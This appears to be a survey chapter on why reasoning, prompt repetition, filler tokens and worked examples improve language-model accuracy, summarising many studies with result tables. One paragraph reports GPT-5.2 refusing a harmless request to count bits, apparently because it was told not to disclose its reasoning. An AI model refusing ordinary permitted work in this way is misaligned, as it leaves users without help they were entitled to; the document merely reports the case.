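Tomlinson and colleagues controlled the length of GPT-5.2's reasoning by switching off its internal reasoning and having it reason in its visible answer, using exactly 50, 100 or 200 words. On triplet matching and reachability, 50 or 100 words recovered only part of the lost accuracy on larger inputs. With 200 words, the model was nearly perfect even at size 101. They conclude that 50 and 100 words are too few for these problems, and that the model's internal reasoning is wasteful.

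The first conclusion is doubtful for triplet matching because of how the researchers made the lists. At size 101, the numbers come from 203 possible values, and the model has to decide whether any two add up to a target modulo 203. In the lists with a match, the researchers planted one matching pair and chose the other 99 numbers at random. Such a list has about 25 matching pairs, and nearly 40% of its numbers have a partner. Someone who checked ten numbers would find a match about 99% of the time, and could safely answer no after finding none. The theorem concerns the worst case, where a single pair may be hidden anywhere in the list. On these lists, a few dozen words could have been enough for a model that sampled the numbers well.

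A word limit can also hurt accuracy by interrupting a method that the model would otherwise have finished. *Broken Chains* (2026) cut models' reasoning to a tenth of the optimal number of tokens. Gemini, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek then did worse than with no explicit reasoning, while Grok stayed accurate. A drop in accuracy under a tight budget therefore doesn't prove that the problem needs more tokens than the budget allows.

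The word limits gave no useful result for majority because GPT-5.2 so often skipped or refused the counting. In one case, it wrote that it couldn't provide the step-by-step count, then correctly reported 13 ones and 12 zeros. Tomlinson and colleagues presume that OpenAI trained or instructed the model not to disclose its internal reasoning, and that it therefore refused a harmless request to count. With internal reasoning on, the model solved majority almost perfectly and used more tokens for longer lists, so it probably does count in that mode.

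### Giving the model the prompt twice

In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) used the simplest form of restating: sending the whole prompt twice in a row. They tested seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek in early 2025. Their tests included GSM8K, MATH, two tasks of their own, and three multiple-choice benchmarks with the question placed either before or after the options.

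| Instruction to the model | Repetition better | Repetition worse | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer without reasoning | 47 | 0 | 23 |
| Think step by step | 5 | 1 | 22 |

They counted a difference if it was significant at the 10% level. At that lenient threshold, chance alone would produce three or four losses in 70 tests, but there were none.

They attribute the benefit of repetition to the causal mask. If the options come first, the model encodes them without access to the question. In the second copy, it encodes them again with access to the question. Consistent with this explanation, repetition helped more when the options came first. Padding the prompt with periods to the same length didn't help, so these models benefited from the second copy and not just from the extra positions.

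The largest gain was on a task that gives the model 50 names and asks for the 25th, where Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite rose from 21% to 97%. This is index lookup, which is easy for a BAPO because it has access to every item's position. Schnabel and colleagues put each item's number next to it in the prompt, so the model only had to match two numbers, but with a plain list of names it has to count. By the second reading of the names, the model has already processed the question, so it can count towards the requested name. Three copies often worked considerably better than two on this task and on another that required finding the name between two given names.

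Leviathan and colleagues expected repeating the prompt to matter little when models think step by step, because written reasoning often begins by restating parts of it. They also observed that models trained by reinforcement learning to reason often learn to repeat the user's request. Restating the prompt may therefore be part of what a chain of thought already does. But models that reason also score higher to begin with, so they have less room to improve.

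In an earlier study, *Asking Again and Again*, Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2024) gave five models questions from three reading-comprehension datasets, stating each question one, three or five times. Repetition made no statistically significant difference. The largest gain was six percentage points, for Llama-3.1 8B when it had to answer from memory.

Unlike the other study, Shaier and colleagues repeated only the question, and they usually put it after the passage, where it could already attend to the whole passage. Extra copies of the question there don't let the model encode the passage again. In one condition they also put the question before the passage, which should have helped if the causal mask was limiting the models, but it made almost no difference. These tasks probably gain little from seeing the question first, since a model can often find the answer to a factual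 question with a single search from the end of the text.

Repeating the whole prompt doesn't always help. *PARTREP* (2026) found that it raised the average score of Qwen 2.5-3B, a small open model, by more than 1.6 percentage points across several benchmarks, but lowered its MMLU score from 62.5% to 60.3%. Gemma 4's MMLU score also fell, from 74.0% to 72.9%, while Llama 3.2's rose slightly. Repeating only a small, selected part of the prompt gave Qwen almost the same average gain without the losses, possibly because the text stayed shorter.

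### What filler tokens can add in theory

Filler tokens are the same for every question, so they contain no information about any particular one. But each filler token's position can attend to the question, so the hidden vector there can differ from one question to the next. A model could therefore use these positions as working space.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) explain in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that filler tokens can't take a transformer out of TC0 if their number is at most a fixed power of the input length n, whereas a long enough chain of written reasoning can. With that much filler, the model is still a transformer with the same number of layers reading a longer text, so a circuit for it still has constant depth and a number of gates bounded by a power of n.

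Filler may still help with some problems inside TC0. Pfau and colleagues classify these by quantifier depth, the number of nested phrases such as "there is" or "for all" needed to state the problem. Checking whether a list contains three entries that sum to zero has depth three, because the condition is that there is an i for which there is a j for which there is a k such that entries i, j and k sum to zero. For a list of n entries, a model with nᵏ filler tokens and suitable position information can handle depth k by giving each combination of k entries its own position. Researchers conjecture that a transformer answering directly can't handle depths above two. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) cites later work by Merrill and Sabharwal and by London and Kanade that also suggests filler can extend what a transformer can express.

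### Small models trained to use dots

Pfau and colleagues tested this by having models look for three entries that sum to zero. Each entry is a short row of digits, and three entries count as summing to zero if the digits in every column add up to a multiple of ten. With the entries 05, 75, 22 and 13, the last three sum to zero because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 are both 10.

There are six pairs among these four entries. A model can assign one dot to each pair and then work in three stages:

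1. One layer fetches the two entries and adds them. For 22 and 13, the sum is 35.
2. The next layer searches the list for an entry that completes the sum, in this case 75.
3. The answer position checks whether any of the dots found one.

No dot has to wait for another, so the number of layers needed doesn't grow with the list.

The researchers trained a transformer with 34 million parameters and four layers on ten million examples. It solved every test problem with lists of 12 entries when it had dots before the answer. A model trained to answer directly got 66%, close to guessing, even after five times as many training steps. Direct answers were also accurate on lists of six entries.

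In their second task, the model had to count the pairs of entries that summed to zero. An unknown shift disguised the digits of every entry, and only the last input token revealed the shift. The filler was a copy of the disguised entries with dots in between, so it also restated the input.

| Before the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.7% |
| A copy of the entries, with dots | 93.6% |
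| The entries written out with the shift undone | 95.1% |

Always giving the most common answer would score 63%. The copy of the input recovered about 90% of the benefit of the written steps, although it contained no results. Restating the input can replace almost everything a chain of thought provides on a problem like this, because the model only needs to reread every entry once it knows the shift, and it can do that at all positions in parallel.

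The models didn't learn this easily. Half of the training examples had to show written solutions that could run in parallel, with one sum for each pair. Models trained only on dots did no better than models that answered directly. Models trained on dots alongside solutions in which each step depended on earlier results also did no better in eight of nine runs. Most human reasoning in training data is sequential in this way, so Pfau and colleagues thought current models were unlikely to benefit from filler. They cited two studies from 2023 in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than with direct answers.

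### Repeats and filler compared on commercial models

By December 2025, this was no longer true of the best models. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) compared repeating the problem with adding filler on many commercial and open models. Each model saw ten examples and then had to answer immediately. The filler was usually a sequence of numbers, such as 1 to 300.

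One set of problems was generated arithmetic with five to seven operations, such as (77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68)), where // means division rounded down to a whole number. The other contained 907 fairly easy competition problems, mostly from an American middle-school contest and Hungarian high-school contests. Greenblatt assembled this set because Claude Opus 4.5 could answer 80% to 90% of older, well-known competition problems without reasoning, regardless of difficulty. The model had presumably memorised them.

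The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models.

| Model | Arithmetic, direct | Ten copies | Count to 100 | Competition, direct | Five copies | Count to 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8 | 59.8 | 58.7 | 45.2 | 51.2 | 51.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2 | 68.3 | 31.8 | 47.1 and 46.1 in two runs | 53.7 | 53.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2 | 60.3 | 56.8 | 39.4 | 46.9 | 46.1 |
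| GPT-5.2 | 25.0 | 33.3 | 26.2 | 27.0 | 31.0 | 29.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.2 | 15.5 | 15.0 | 31.6 | 35.8 | 32.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16.7 | 17.2 | 18.0 | 28.2 | 29.8 | 30.4 |
| GPT-4o | 15.0 | 14.3 | 14.2 | 19.2 | 19.1 | 18.4 |

Stronger models tended to benefit more. Claude Opus 3, from 2024, was the first to show a measurable gain, rising from 19.2% to 21.9% on the competition problems when given five copies of each problem. Weaker models gained more from copies than from filler, while Opus 4.5 gained about equally from both.

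Gemini 3 Pro is an exception. Its accuracy on arithmetic rose from 53% to 68% with repeats but fell to 32% with filler. But on the competition problems, filler helped it as much as repeats did, so the model can use filler positions. The filler in both cases was a list of numbers, which may be easier to confuse with an arithmetic expression than with a word problem. This is a guess, and the other strong models didn't have this difficulty.

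For Opus 4.5, Greenblatt also varied the number of copies and the length of the filler.

| Before the answer | Arithmetic | Competition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 copy of the problem | 46.2 | 45.2 |
| 2 copies | 55.1 | 49.2 |
| 3 copies | 58.5 | 51.3 |
| 10 copies | 60.4 | 51.5 |
| 40 copies | 59.9 | |
| 1 copy and a count to 30 | 56.5 | 49.0 |
| 1 copy and a count to 300 | 57.5 | 51.0 |
| 1 copy and a count to 1,000 | 55.5 | 51.5 |
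| 1 copy and a count to 3,000 | | 50.2 |

The second copy brings more than half of the total gain, and copies beyond the first few add almost nothing. The causal mask can explain why a second copy helps, but not why a count helps nearly as much, since a count doesn't let the model encode the problem again. Rows of dots and meaningless Latin text also raised this model's score on the competition problems to 50% or 51%, so the extra positions seem to matter more for this model than what they contain.

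A reader suggested that the prompt might imply that a correct answer was especially important. Greenblatt tested this by telling Opus 4.5 that filler would follow and then leaving it out. The model scored 45.8%, almost the same as when the prompt didn't mention filler. It scored 51.1% when the filler was included but the prompt called it a distraction. The improvement therefore comes from the tokens themselves, and the way the prompt describes them has little effect.

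### How much of the gap repeats can close

Greenblatt also let Opus 4.5 reason in writing on the competition problems, with a budget of 12,000 tokens. It then got 90.6% right. With five copies of the problem, the share of the improvement that restating recovers is

(51.2 − 45.2) / (90.6 − 45.2) = 6.0 / 45.4 ≈ 0.13,

or about an eighth. Filler recovers almost the same share.

The reasoning budget was much longer than five copies of a short problem, but its length probably doesn't explain why it helped so much more. Counting to 3,000 also gives the model thousands of extra positions, yet the model still scored only 50.2%. In the original BAPO, a second copy of the input would be enough to solve any yes-or-no problem. The small gain from repeating the input suggests that Tomlinson and colleagues were right to rule that out.

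Copies and filler let the model reread the problem from many new positions, but the model never writes down a result. These tests therefore leave out the part of the storage argument in which earlier results determine what the model looks for next. If the model lacked only chances to reread, copies should have closed most of the gap. They did not, so for these problems, most of the benefit of reasoning must come from something else that written steps provide.

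The remaining seven eighths could come from rereading guided by written results, as the storage argument holds, or just as well from serial depth. Copies and filler provide neither, so these tests can't show how much each contributes. The comparison is also uneven, because developers train models extensively to reason in writing but, as far as anyone has reported, don't train them to answer after several copies of a problem.

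The share also depends on the task. For the small models that had to undo a shift, a copy recovered 90% of the benefit, because they could do all of the work in parallel. Competition problems usually require several steps in order. Greenblatt notes that repeats and filler helped especially with arithmetic, and that the results would look the same if they helped with nothing else. The six points might therefore come from the model calculating more reliably within solutions it could already find.

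### What happens at the filler positions

In *Reading Between the Dots* (July 2026), Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks examined two large open models while they processed filler (dots, numbers or letters placed between the question and the answer). They chose problems with clear intermediate results.

| Problem | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| The age at which Mozart died, plus 93 | 54% to 72% | |
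| The sum of two elements' atomic numbers | 21% to 24% | 27% to 36% |
| The last letter of the capital of an Indian state | 61% to 70% | 69% to 75% |
| A short system of equations | 31% to 61% | 18% to 36% |

Filler placed before the question didn't help. This is expected if the model uses the filler positions to work on the question, because the causal mask prevents positions before the question from attending to it.

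When DeepSeek V3 had no filler tokens, the answer position's attention to the question peaked at 15.8%, in layer 40. Adding filler cut the figure at that layer to 3% or 4%. The answer position attended to the filler instead, and the filler positions attended to the question. So the model rereads the question from the filler positions, and the answer position then collects the results.

To see what these positions contained, the researchers converted hidden vectors from the middle of the network directly into predicted tokens. When the model added two atomic numbers, the first appeared early in the filler and the second later. If the model answered correctly, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer, but if it answered wrongly, both numbers were usually present and the sum was missing. Without filler, the two numbers were harder to detect and not clearly separated.

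This is direct evidence that extra positions can relieve crowding in a single vector, as the storage argument predicts. But crowding can't fully explain the effect of filler. It should affect sums of two facts more than sums of one fact and a given number, yet filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy by only three points on the two-fact sums, compared with 18 on the others.

Brauer and colleagues also checked whether the model used this information. They took 500 pairs of problems with the same number to add but different facts, and moved the keys and values at the filler positions from one problem to the other. The first problem's answer then rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's predictions for the second, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. So the contents of the filler positions affect the answer, but other information in the model usually outweighs them.

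The researchers compared filler with a written solution on the systems of equations. With filler, the intermediate values formed in the same order from lower to higher layers as in a direct answer, but were spread over more positions. In a written solution, each value formed just before the model wrote it. This matches the theory that filler adds positions to a single pass, while written steps add new passes.

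Some filler helps in a different way. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 17 kinds of filler on Qwen3-235B. On four-digit multiplication, the kinds that did the most harm with no examples in the prompt helped the most with ten. Without examples, some filler still helped after the researchers blocked it from attending to anything before it. Those positions could not have processed the question, so the filler must have helped in some other way, perhaps by changing how the model distributes its attention.

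### Newer models

Baherwani and colleagues also compared 13 models on 1,000 problems of each kind, with reasoning switched off and a count from 1 to 100 as the filler. The arithmetic problems followed Greenblatt's design. The table gives accuracy in percent without and with filler for seven of the models.

| Model | Arithmetic | Four-digit multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 to 57.0 | 71.8 to 81.8 |
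| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7 to 91.7 | 65.7 to 72.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 to 61.7 | 96.0 to 97.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2 to 26.2 | 33.2 to 30.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 to 99.9 | 98.5 to 100.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 to 32.7 | 70.6 to 77.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9 to 16.0 | 99.3 to 99.2 |

The arithmetic result for Opus 4.5 is almost the same as Greenblatt's. Gemini 3 Flash gained about 11 points from the kind of filler that had lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score by 21, so counting doesn't confuse all Gemini models. The 30-point gain for Opus 4.6 is less certain because, for that model and the two GPT models, the researchers couldn't insert the filler into the model's answer themselves. They warn that this may have affected which answers they could count.

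Filler can also change a model's behaviour in ways unrelated to working space. When the filler between a multiplication problem and its answer was a list of animals or colours, Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy fell almost to zero, and the model wrote long texts instead of short answers.

GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of these problems without filler or visible reasoning, while GPT-5.2 had solved only about a quarter of the arithmetic problems. The researchers couldn't control how each company ran its models, so they couldn't rule out hidden processing. Either way, problems with five to seven operations are too easy to show how much GPT-5.5 gains from extra positions. Developers have since replaced it with stronger models, and a useful test of those would require longer calculations or other problems they can't yet answer directly.

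## Worked examples in the prompt

In 2022, most language models answered a mathematical problem directly unless the prompt got them to write out the solution. The usual method, chain-of-thought prompting, was to put a few worked examples before the question, each with its solution steps and answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google wrote eight such examples by hand for *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). In one, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The solution is that the cans hold 6 balls, and 5 + 6 = 11. For comparison, they also gave the models examples with only the answers. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems that each model solved.

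| Model | Examples with answers only | Examples with steps |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 17.9 | 56.9 |
| Codex | 19.7 | 63.1 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| LaMDA, 137 billion parameters | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| PaLM, 8 billion parameters | 4.9 | 4.1 |

Small models wrote fluent solutions that made no sense, which slightly lowered their scores. The gain from worked examples also depended on how many steps a problem took. On problems with a single operation, the largest PaLM scored 94.1% whether or not the examples included worked solutions. On MultiArith, whose problems take several operations, worked examples raised its score from 42.2% to 94.7%. Either limited storage or limited serial depth would produce this pattern.

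Writing out steps didn't guarantee that the model used the right numbers. Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's wrong solutions, and in 16% of them the reasoning was right except for a wrong number. In one problem, a coach earns $30 an hour and works 15 hours a week for 50 weeks. The model computed the coach's yearly hours as 15 × 30 instead of 15 × 50. At each step the model has to look up numbers in the question, and here it took the hourly pay instead of the number of weeks.

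### Equations, dots and late reasoning

Wei and colleagues then varied the content of the examples to find out which part of the method mattered. These are LaMDA's scores on GSM8K and on MAWPS, a collection of mostly easier word problems.

| What the examples showed | GSM8K | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5 | 43.2 |
| An equation, then the answer | 5.4 | 50.1 |
| Dots, then the answer | 6.4 | 41.3 |
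| The answer, then the steps | 6.1 | 43.6 |
| The steps, then the answer | 14.3 | 57.9 |

Prompting for the equation alone tests whether steps help only because they lead the model to write down the right calculation. On MAWPS, the equation alone gave nearly half of the benefit, but on GSM8K it gave none. In one problem, a player scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes and 25% more in the next 20. LaMDA wrote the equation 4 + 20 × 0.25, which takes 25% of the minutes instead of the points. It gave the answer as 6, although the expression equals 9, which happens to be the right answer. When the model wrote steps in words, it first restated that the player scored 25% more, then computed 4 × 1.25 = 5, then added the two scores. To write the equation straight away, it had to work out how all the quantities were related without any partial results.

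The dots test whether extra positions alone are enough to improve answers. LaMDA wrote as many dots as the equation had characters and did no better than when it answered directly. Extra positions therefore don't explain LaMDA's gains from intermediate reasoning, though some later models do gain a little from filler tokens.

Putting the steps after the answer is the most useful test here, because the prompt still contains the complete worked solutions. If these helped by activating relevant knowledge, or by giving the answer position earlier text to attend to, the score should have gone up. It didn't, so the examples seem to have helped LaMDA only through the steps it wrote before answering. Wei and colleagues also ran these tests on the largest PaLM and drew the same conclusions.

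### Getting the model to write, or showing it how

A worked example can help just by getting the model to write steps, in which case its content hardly matters. It can also contain a pattern for each step, which the model looks up when it reaches that step. In *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, Krishnamurthy (2026) distinguishes examples, which determine which task the model performs, from a chain of thought, which determines how it carries out the computation; a worked example can do both.

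On arithmetic, the content of the examples mattered little. Two other members of the Google team wrote their own solutions to the same eight problems, and LaMDA scored 15.5% and 17.6% on GSM8K with these, compared with 14.3% with the originals. With three random sets of examples from the GSM8K training data, it scored between 12.6% and 12.7%. We would expect such small differences if examples mainly get the model to write steps.

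Other tasks depended more on the pattern. When the team wanted a model to reverse a list of five items, two members couldn't write examples that worked, but a third wrote a set that worked perfectly. In another task, the model had to join the last letters of several words. Given examples with two words, the largest PaLM solved 94.8% of cases with three words and 63.0% with four, so it could repeat the step for a single word more times than any example had.

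*Unveiling the Statistical Foundations of Chain-of-Thought Prompting Methods* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows what such a lookup involves with a task in which the model has to double a country's telephone code. The paper's first example is the United States, and the France row is added here for illustration.

| | Country | Step | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | United States | 1 | 2 |
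| Example | France | 33 | 66 |
| New question | Japan | 81 | 162 |

The first two columns of the examples pair each country with its telephone code, and the model needs only these to write the step for Japan. It then needs only the last two columns, which show the code being doubled, to write the answer. Without the middle column, it would have to infer from "United States, 2" and "France, 66" that telephone codes were involved. GPT-3.5 gave the right answer for Japan with worked examples but failed with answer-only examples.

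### Filtering the examples

Li, Papailiopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Chain-of-Thought*, turn this into a precise account. Suppose each example consists of an input x, intermediate results s₁, s₂ and so on, and an answer. To write result number ℓ for a new input, the model does two things:

1. It filters the examples, keeping only the pairs (s_(ℓ−1), s_ℓ) and its own last result.
2. It infers from those pairs the rule for a single step, and applies the rule to its last result.

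The model then filters the examples again for the next result. Li and colleagues prove that a transformer can do this filtering with a fixed number of layers, however many examples the prompt contains. This fits well with the argument about fixed-size storage, since the model returns to the same examples at every step and uses a different part of them each time.

Researchers tested the account on small transformers with the GPT-2 design. Each input was a list of 10 numbers. The model had to compute 8 weighted sums of them, replace any negative sums with zero, and combine the results into one answer using another set of weights. The weights changed with every prompt, so the models couldn't learn them in training and had to infer them from the examples.

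| Examples contain the middle results | Model writes the middle results | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | even the largest model fails with 100 examples |
| yes | no | a 12-layer model succeeds, a 6-layer model fails |
| yes | yes | the 6-layer model succeeds with about 60 examples |

The second row separates the two ways an example can help. Unlike LaMDA, these models benefited from steps in the examples without writing any steps themselves. The difference is probably in what the models had to learn from the examples. This task has 88 unknown weights, and a worked example provides nine numbers from which to infer them, while an answer-only example provides one. A grade-school problem has no hidden weights, so a model that can already add and multiply learns little from worked steps.

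Writing out the intermediate results let a smaller model do the task. The larger, 12-layer model also had twice as many attention heads and used vectors twice as long, so the comparison doesn't show whether the written results made up for having fewer layers or less internal storage.

Li and colleagues looked for the filtering in a longer, six-step task, where each step applied one of four fixed transformations to a list of five numbers. A model that wrote out all six results learned to get them right after seeing a single worked example. A model that answered directly would have had to recognise which of 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations the prompt was using, and it never learned to do so. When the researchers replaced the parts of the example that the current step didn't need with random numbers, the step-by-step model's error stayed the same, so it must have been ignoring those parts at each step.

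These models were trained only on such tasks. Li and colleagues leave open how far the account applies to code or mathematics in ordinary language.

### Fitting a line step by step

Gradient descent is a natural case in which a model might need the same examples again and again. Suppose the prompt contains two pairs of numbers, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the task is to find the w for which y = wx. The method starts from a guess and repeatedly moves it in the direction that reduces the squared errors. With a step size of 0.1, each update is

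new w = w − 0.1 × [1 × (1w − 2) + 2 × (2w − 4)].

The bracket has one term for each pair. Starting from w = 0, the model writes the following values.

| Current w | Term from (1, 2) | Term from (2, 4) | Value written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −8 | 1.0 |
| 1.0 | −1 | −4 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | −2 | 1.75 |

Each update uses the value the model has just written and both pairs from the prompt. The correct value is 2, and each update halves the error, so after ten updates it is about 0.002.

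Huang, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-Step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought*, study this task with d unknown weights and n examples. (They divide the bracket by the number of examples, so their step size would be 0.2 for the same values.) Their transformer has a single attention layer without the softmax, the operation that turns scores into positive weights. If it has to answer directly, the best it can do on random problems is a single step of gradient descent from zero, which gives

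w = (1 / (n + d + 1)) × Σ xᵢyᵢ.

For the two pairs above, this is 10/4 = 2.5, which is far from correct. If the same transformer writes out its estimates, it can perform one step of gradient descent per estimate and get arbitrarily close to the correct answer. When the number of examples is a large enough multiple of d, the number of estimates it needs grows only like log d. Huang and colleagues also prove that training on correct sequences of estimates leads the model to weights that carry out this procedure, whereas most of the constructions in earlier sections only show that suitable weights exist.

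The model doesn't strictly have to reread the pairs here. The bracket simplifies to 5w − 10, where 5 is the sum of the squared inputs and 10 is the sum of each input times its output. A model that had stored these two numbers could do every update from them, and it would need no more storage for a thousand pairs than for two. It could even skip the updates and find the final w by dividing 10 by 5.

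With d weights, the summary takes d(d + 1)/2 + d numbers. For 100 weights that is 5,150, more than the 4,096 in a hidden vector of Llama-3-8B, so rereading saves room when there are many weights. But the layer that Huang and colleagues analyse has no softmax, so its attention can be computed from this kind of fixed-size summary. Their theorem therefore shows that making several passes in a row (serial depth) helps, but not that the model has to return to the original examples. They also cite constructions in which a deeper transformer performs several steps of gradient descent in a single pass.

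### How many examples it takes

If the only example is the United States, with code 1 and answer 2, the rule could be to double the code or to add one. A second example, France, with code 33 and answer 66, rules out adding one. Hu and colleagues build a general theory on this. They assume that each document in the model's training text contains examples of one hidden task, and that the examples in a prompt are independent samples from such a task. A well-trained model then performs roughly Bayesian averaging. It averages the predictions of all the tasks it has learned, giving more weight to those that fit the examples.

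They split the model's error into two parts. One part comes from uncertainty about which task the prompt is about, and it falls exponentially with the number of examples. If each example is four times as probable under the right task as under a rival one, five examples favour the right task by a factor of 4⁵ = 1,024, and ten by about a million. The other part comes from imperfect training, and examples in the prompt don't reduce it.

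In this theory, worked examples do at least as well as answer-only examples on average over tasks. They can do worse for a particular task or prompt if the steps aren't informative enough about the task.

A grade-school word problem usually makes it clear what the model has to do, so examples can remove little uncertainty about the task. If a model gets such a problem wrong, the error is probably the kind that more examples can't reduce. This is an extrapolation from the theory, which Hu and colleagues tested on a synthetic task.

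### Examples for a single step

If models look up patterns in worked examples, an example should help most when it contains the step the model is about to take. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *BoostStep* on competition and college mathematics. They had GPT-4o divide a large collection of solutions into steps. At each step of a new problem, the model first drafts the step without help. A program then searches the collection for the step most like the draft and shows it to the model, along with the problem it came from and the steps before it. The model then writes the final version of its step. If nothing in the collection is similar enough, the model gets no example.

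Searching for examples by comparing steps can find useful ones that comparing whole problems would miss. In one case, two problems had a similarity of only 0.01, but both involved squaring x + 1/x, and those steps had a similarity of 0.81.

| Model and test | No examples | Four whole problems | An example per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, average of seven benchmarks | 66.0 | 67.2 | 70.6 |
| GPT-4o, OlympiadBench | 40.6 | 39.3 | 43.3 |
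| Qwen2.5-Math-72B, average of seven benchmarks | 73.6 | 73.8 | 75.8 |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2024 | 43.3 | 38.9 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 80.0 | 70.0 | 82.2 |

Using whole problems as examples raised scores slightly on average but lowered them on several of the harder tests. The AIME results are uncertain because the test has only 30 problems and each model attempted it three times. For DeepSeek-R1, step-level examples led to two more correct answers out of 90, and whole-problem examples led to nine fewer.

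The method worked best when the program searched with the draft. On the AMC 12 competition, GPT-4o scored 53.6% without examples and 63.0% with the full method. The score was 57.2% when the program searched with the previous step instead of the draft, and 56.5% when it used the whole solution so far. A good lookup therefore depends on what the model is about to do, which the problem and the earlier steps don't determine well enough. The same is true of attention in the storage argument, although here an ordinary search program does the lookup.

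Zhang and colleagues attribute the results to where the errors occur. They had GPT-4o-mini compare wrong solutions with correct ones, and it traced up to 99.2% of GPT-4o's errors to a particular step rather than to the general approach. That figure is less striking than it sounds, because a wrong solution nearly always has a first wrong step, even if the approach was bad.

In *Process In-Context Learning*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) insert an example only when the model seems stuck. Their system detects words such as "wait" and "maybe", which tend to appear where the model's next token is uncertain. It then pauses the model and prompts it to describe any point of confusion. If the response identifies a problem, the system finds an example that fits both the question and the description, and inserts it into the unfinished solution.

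The experiments used two small reasoning models trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. The table gives their average accuracy across GSM8K, MATH-500, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024.

| | Qwen version, 7 billion parameters | Llama version, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No example | 77.7 | 67.8 |
| One example before the question, chosen in eight different ways | 72.0 to 77.6 | 62.1 to 68.4 |
| One example inserted during the solution | 83.0 | 72.7 |

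About four fifths of the Qwen model's gain comes from the two competition tests, which are small. On AIME 2024, it improved from 50% to 60% by solving three more problems.

The timing and the choice of example both seem to matter. When the system inserted an example at every "wait" or "maybe" without checking for confusion, the Qwen model solved 53.3% of the AIME problems. When the system checked for confusion but inserted a random example, the model solved 50.0%, the same as with no example. Allowing three or four interruptions instead of one also lowered accuracy.

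In one GSM8K problem, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which increases its value by 150%. Without an inserted example, the model took 150% of the total cost of $130,000 and got a profit of $65,000. When an example was inserted, it took 150% of the original $80,000 and got the correct answer, $70,000. The arithmetic was correct both times, and the example helped the model apply the percentage to the right quantity.

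The causal mask may also explain why the inserted examples worked better. When an example comes in the middle of a solution, the model can attend to the question and the unfinished reasoning as it encodes the example. Gao and colleagues changed both the choice of example and its position, so testing this explanation would require comparing the same example in both places.

### Models that write steps anyway

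If worked examples help mainly by getting a model to write steps, they should lose their value once the model does so without them. By 2025 this had largely happened. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* tested open models, including the Qwen2.5 series with up to 72 billion parameters, on GSM8K and MATH. Every prompt told the model to reason step by step, and adding eight worked examples usually made no difference or lowered accuracy slightly, however the researchers chose them. Examples with solutions written by stronger models worked better than the traditional ones, but still rarely beat using no examples.

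Some of the apparent benefit of examples came from the scoring. Common evaluation software took the last number in a response as the answer, but models given no examples often put their answer in a box and then kept writing. Examples led the models to finish with the answer, so their scores rose even though their reasoning hadn't improved. Once the researchers corrected the scoring, the models did best on GSM8K without examples.

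Weak and old models such as Llama-2 7B, the first Qwen 7B and the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 still reasoned better with examples, even though the prompt already asked for steps. The examples must therefore have given these models more than a cue to write steps, perhaps a pattern for steps they couldn't produce reliably by themselves.

The paper concludes that strong models ignore the examples, partly because replacing half of the examples' tokens with "XXX" hardly affected the largest model. But the examples did change what some models wrote. Llama-3.1 8B got 182 GSM8K problems wrong with the examples and 183 without them, but only 91 of those problems were the same. The examples seem to have led the model to reason differently, but no better on average.

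Worked examples can sharply lower the accuracy of models trained specifically to reason. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave such models long solutions by DeepSeek-R1 to closely related problems. On AIME 2025, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA-Diamond, three examples lowered it by only 4% to 8%. Some of the models had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so an unfamiliar style can't explain the drop. Wang and colleagues report that DeepSeek leaves examples out of its own evaluations and that OpenAI advises against chain-of-thought prompts for its reasoning models.

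Wang and colleagues found that models copied from worked examples and carried over the wrong method, although the theory of Hu and colleagues suggests that each added example should make the task clearer. One AIME problem asks for ways to choose chairs without choosing three in a row. The worked example had forbidden neighbouring pairs, and the model applied that stricter rule to the new problem.

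Wang and colleagues' illustration of copying is less convincing. The example splits the digits 1 to 8 into two groups with sums of about 18. The new problem is about eight-digit numbers that use the same digits and are divisible by 22, and the model concluded that the digits in odd places and those in even places must each sum to 18. This is correct, although they call it a mistake. For a number to be divisible by 11, the two sums must differ by a multiple of 11. The sums add up to 36, and four different digits sum to at least 10, so both must be 18. The model may still have copied 18 from the example without deriving it.

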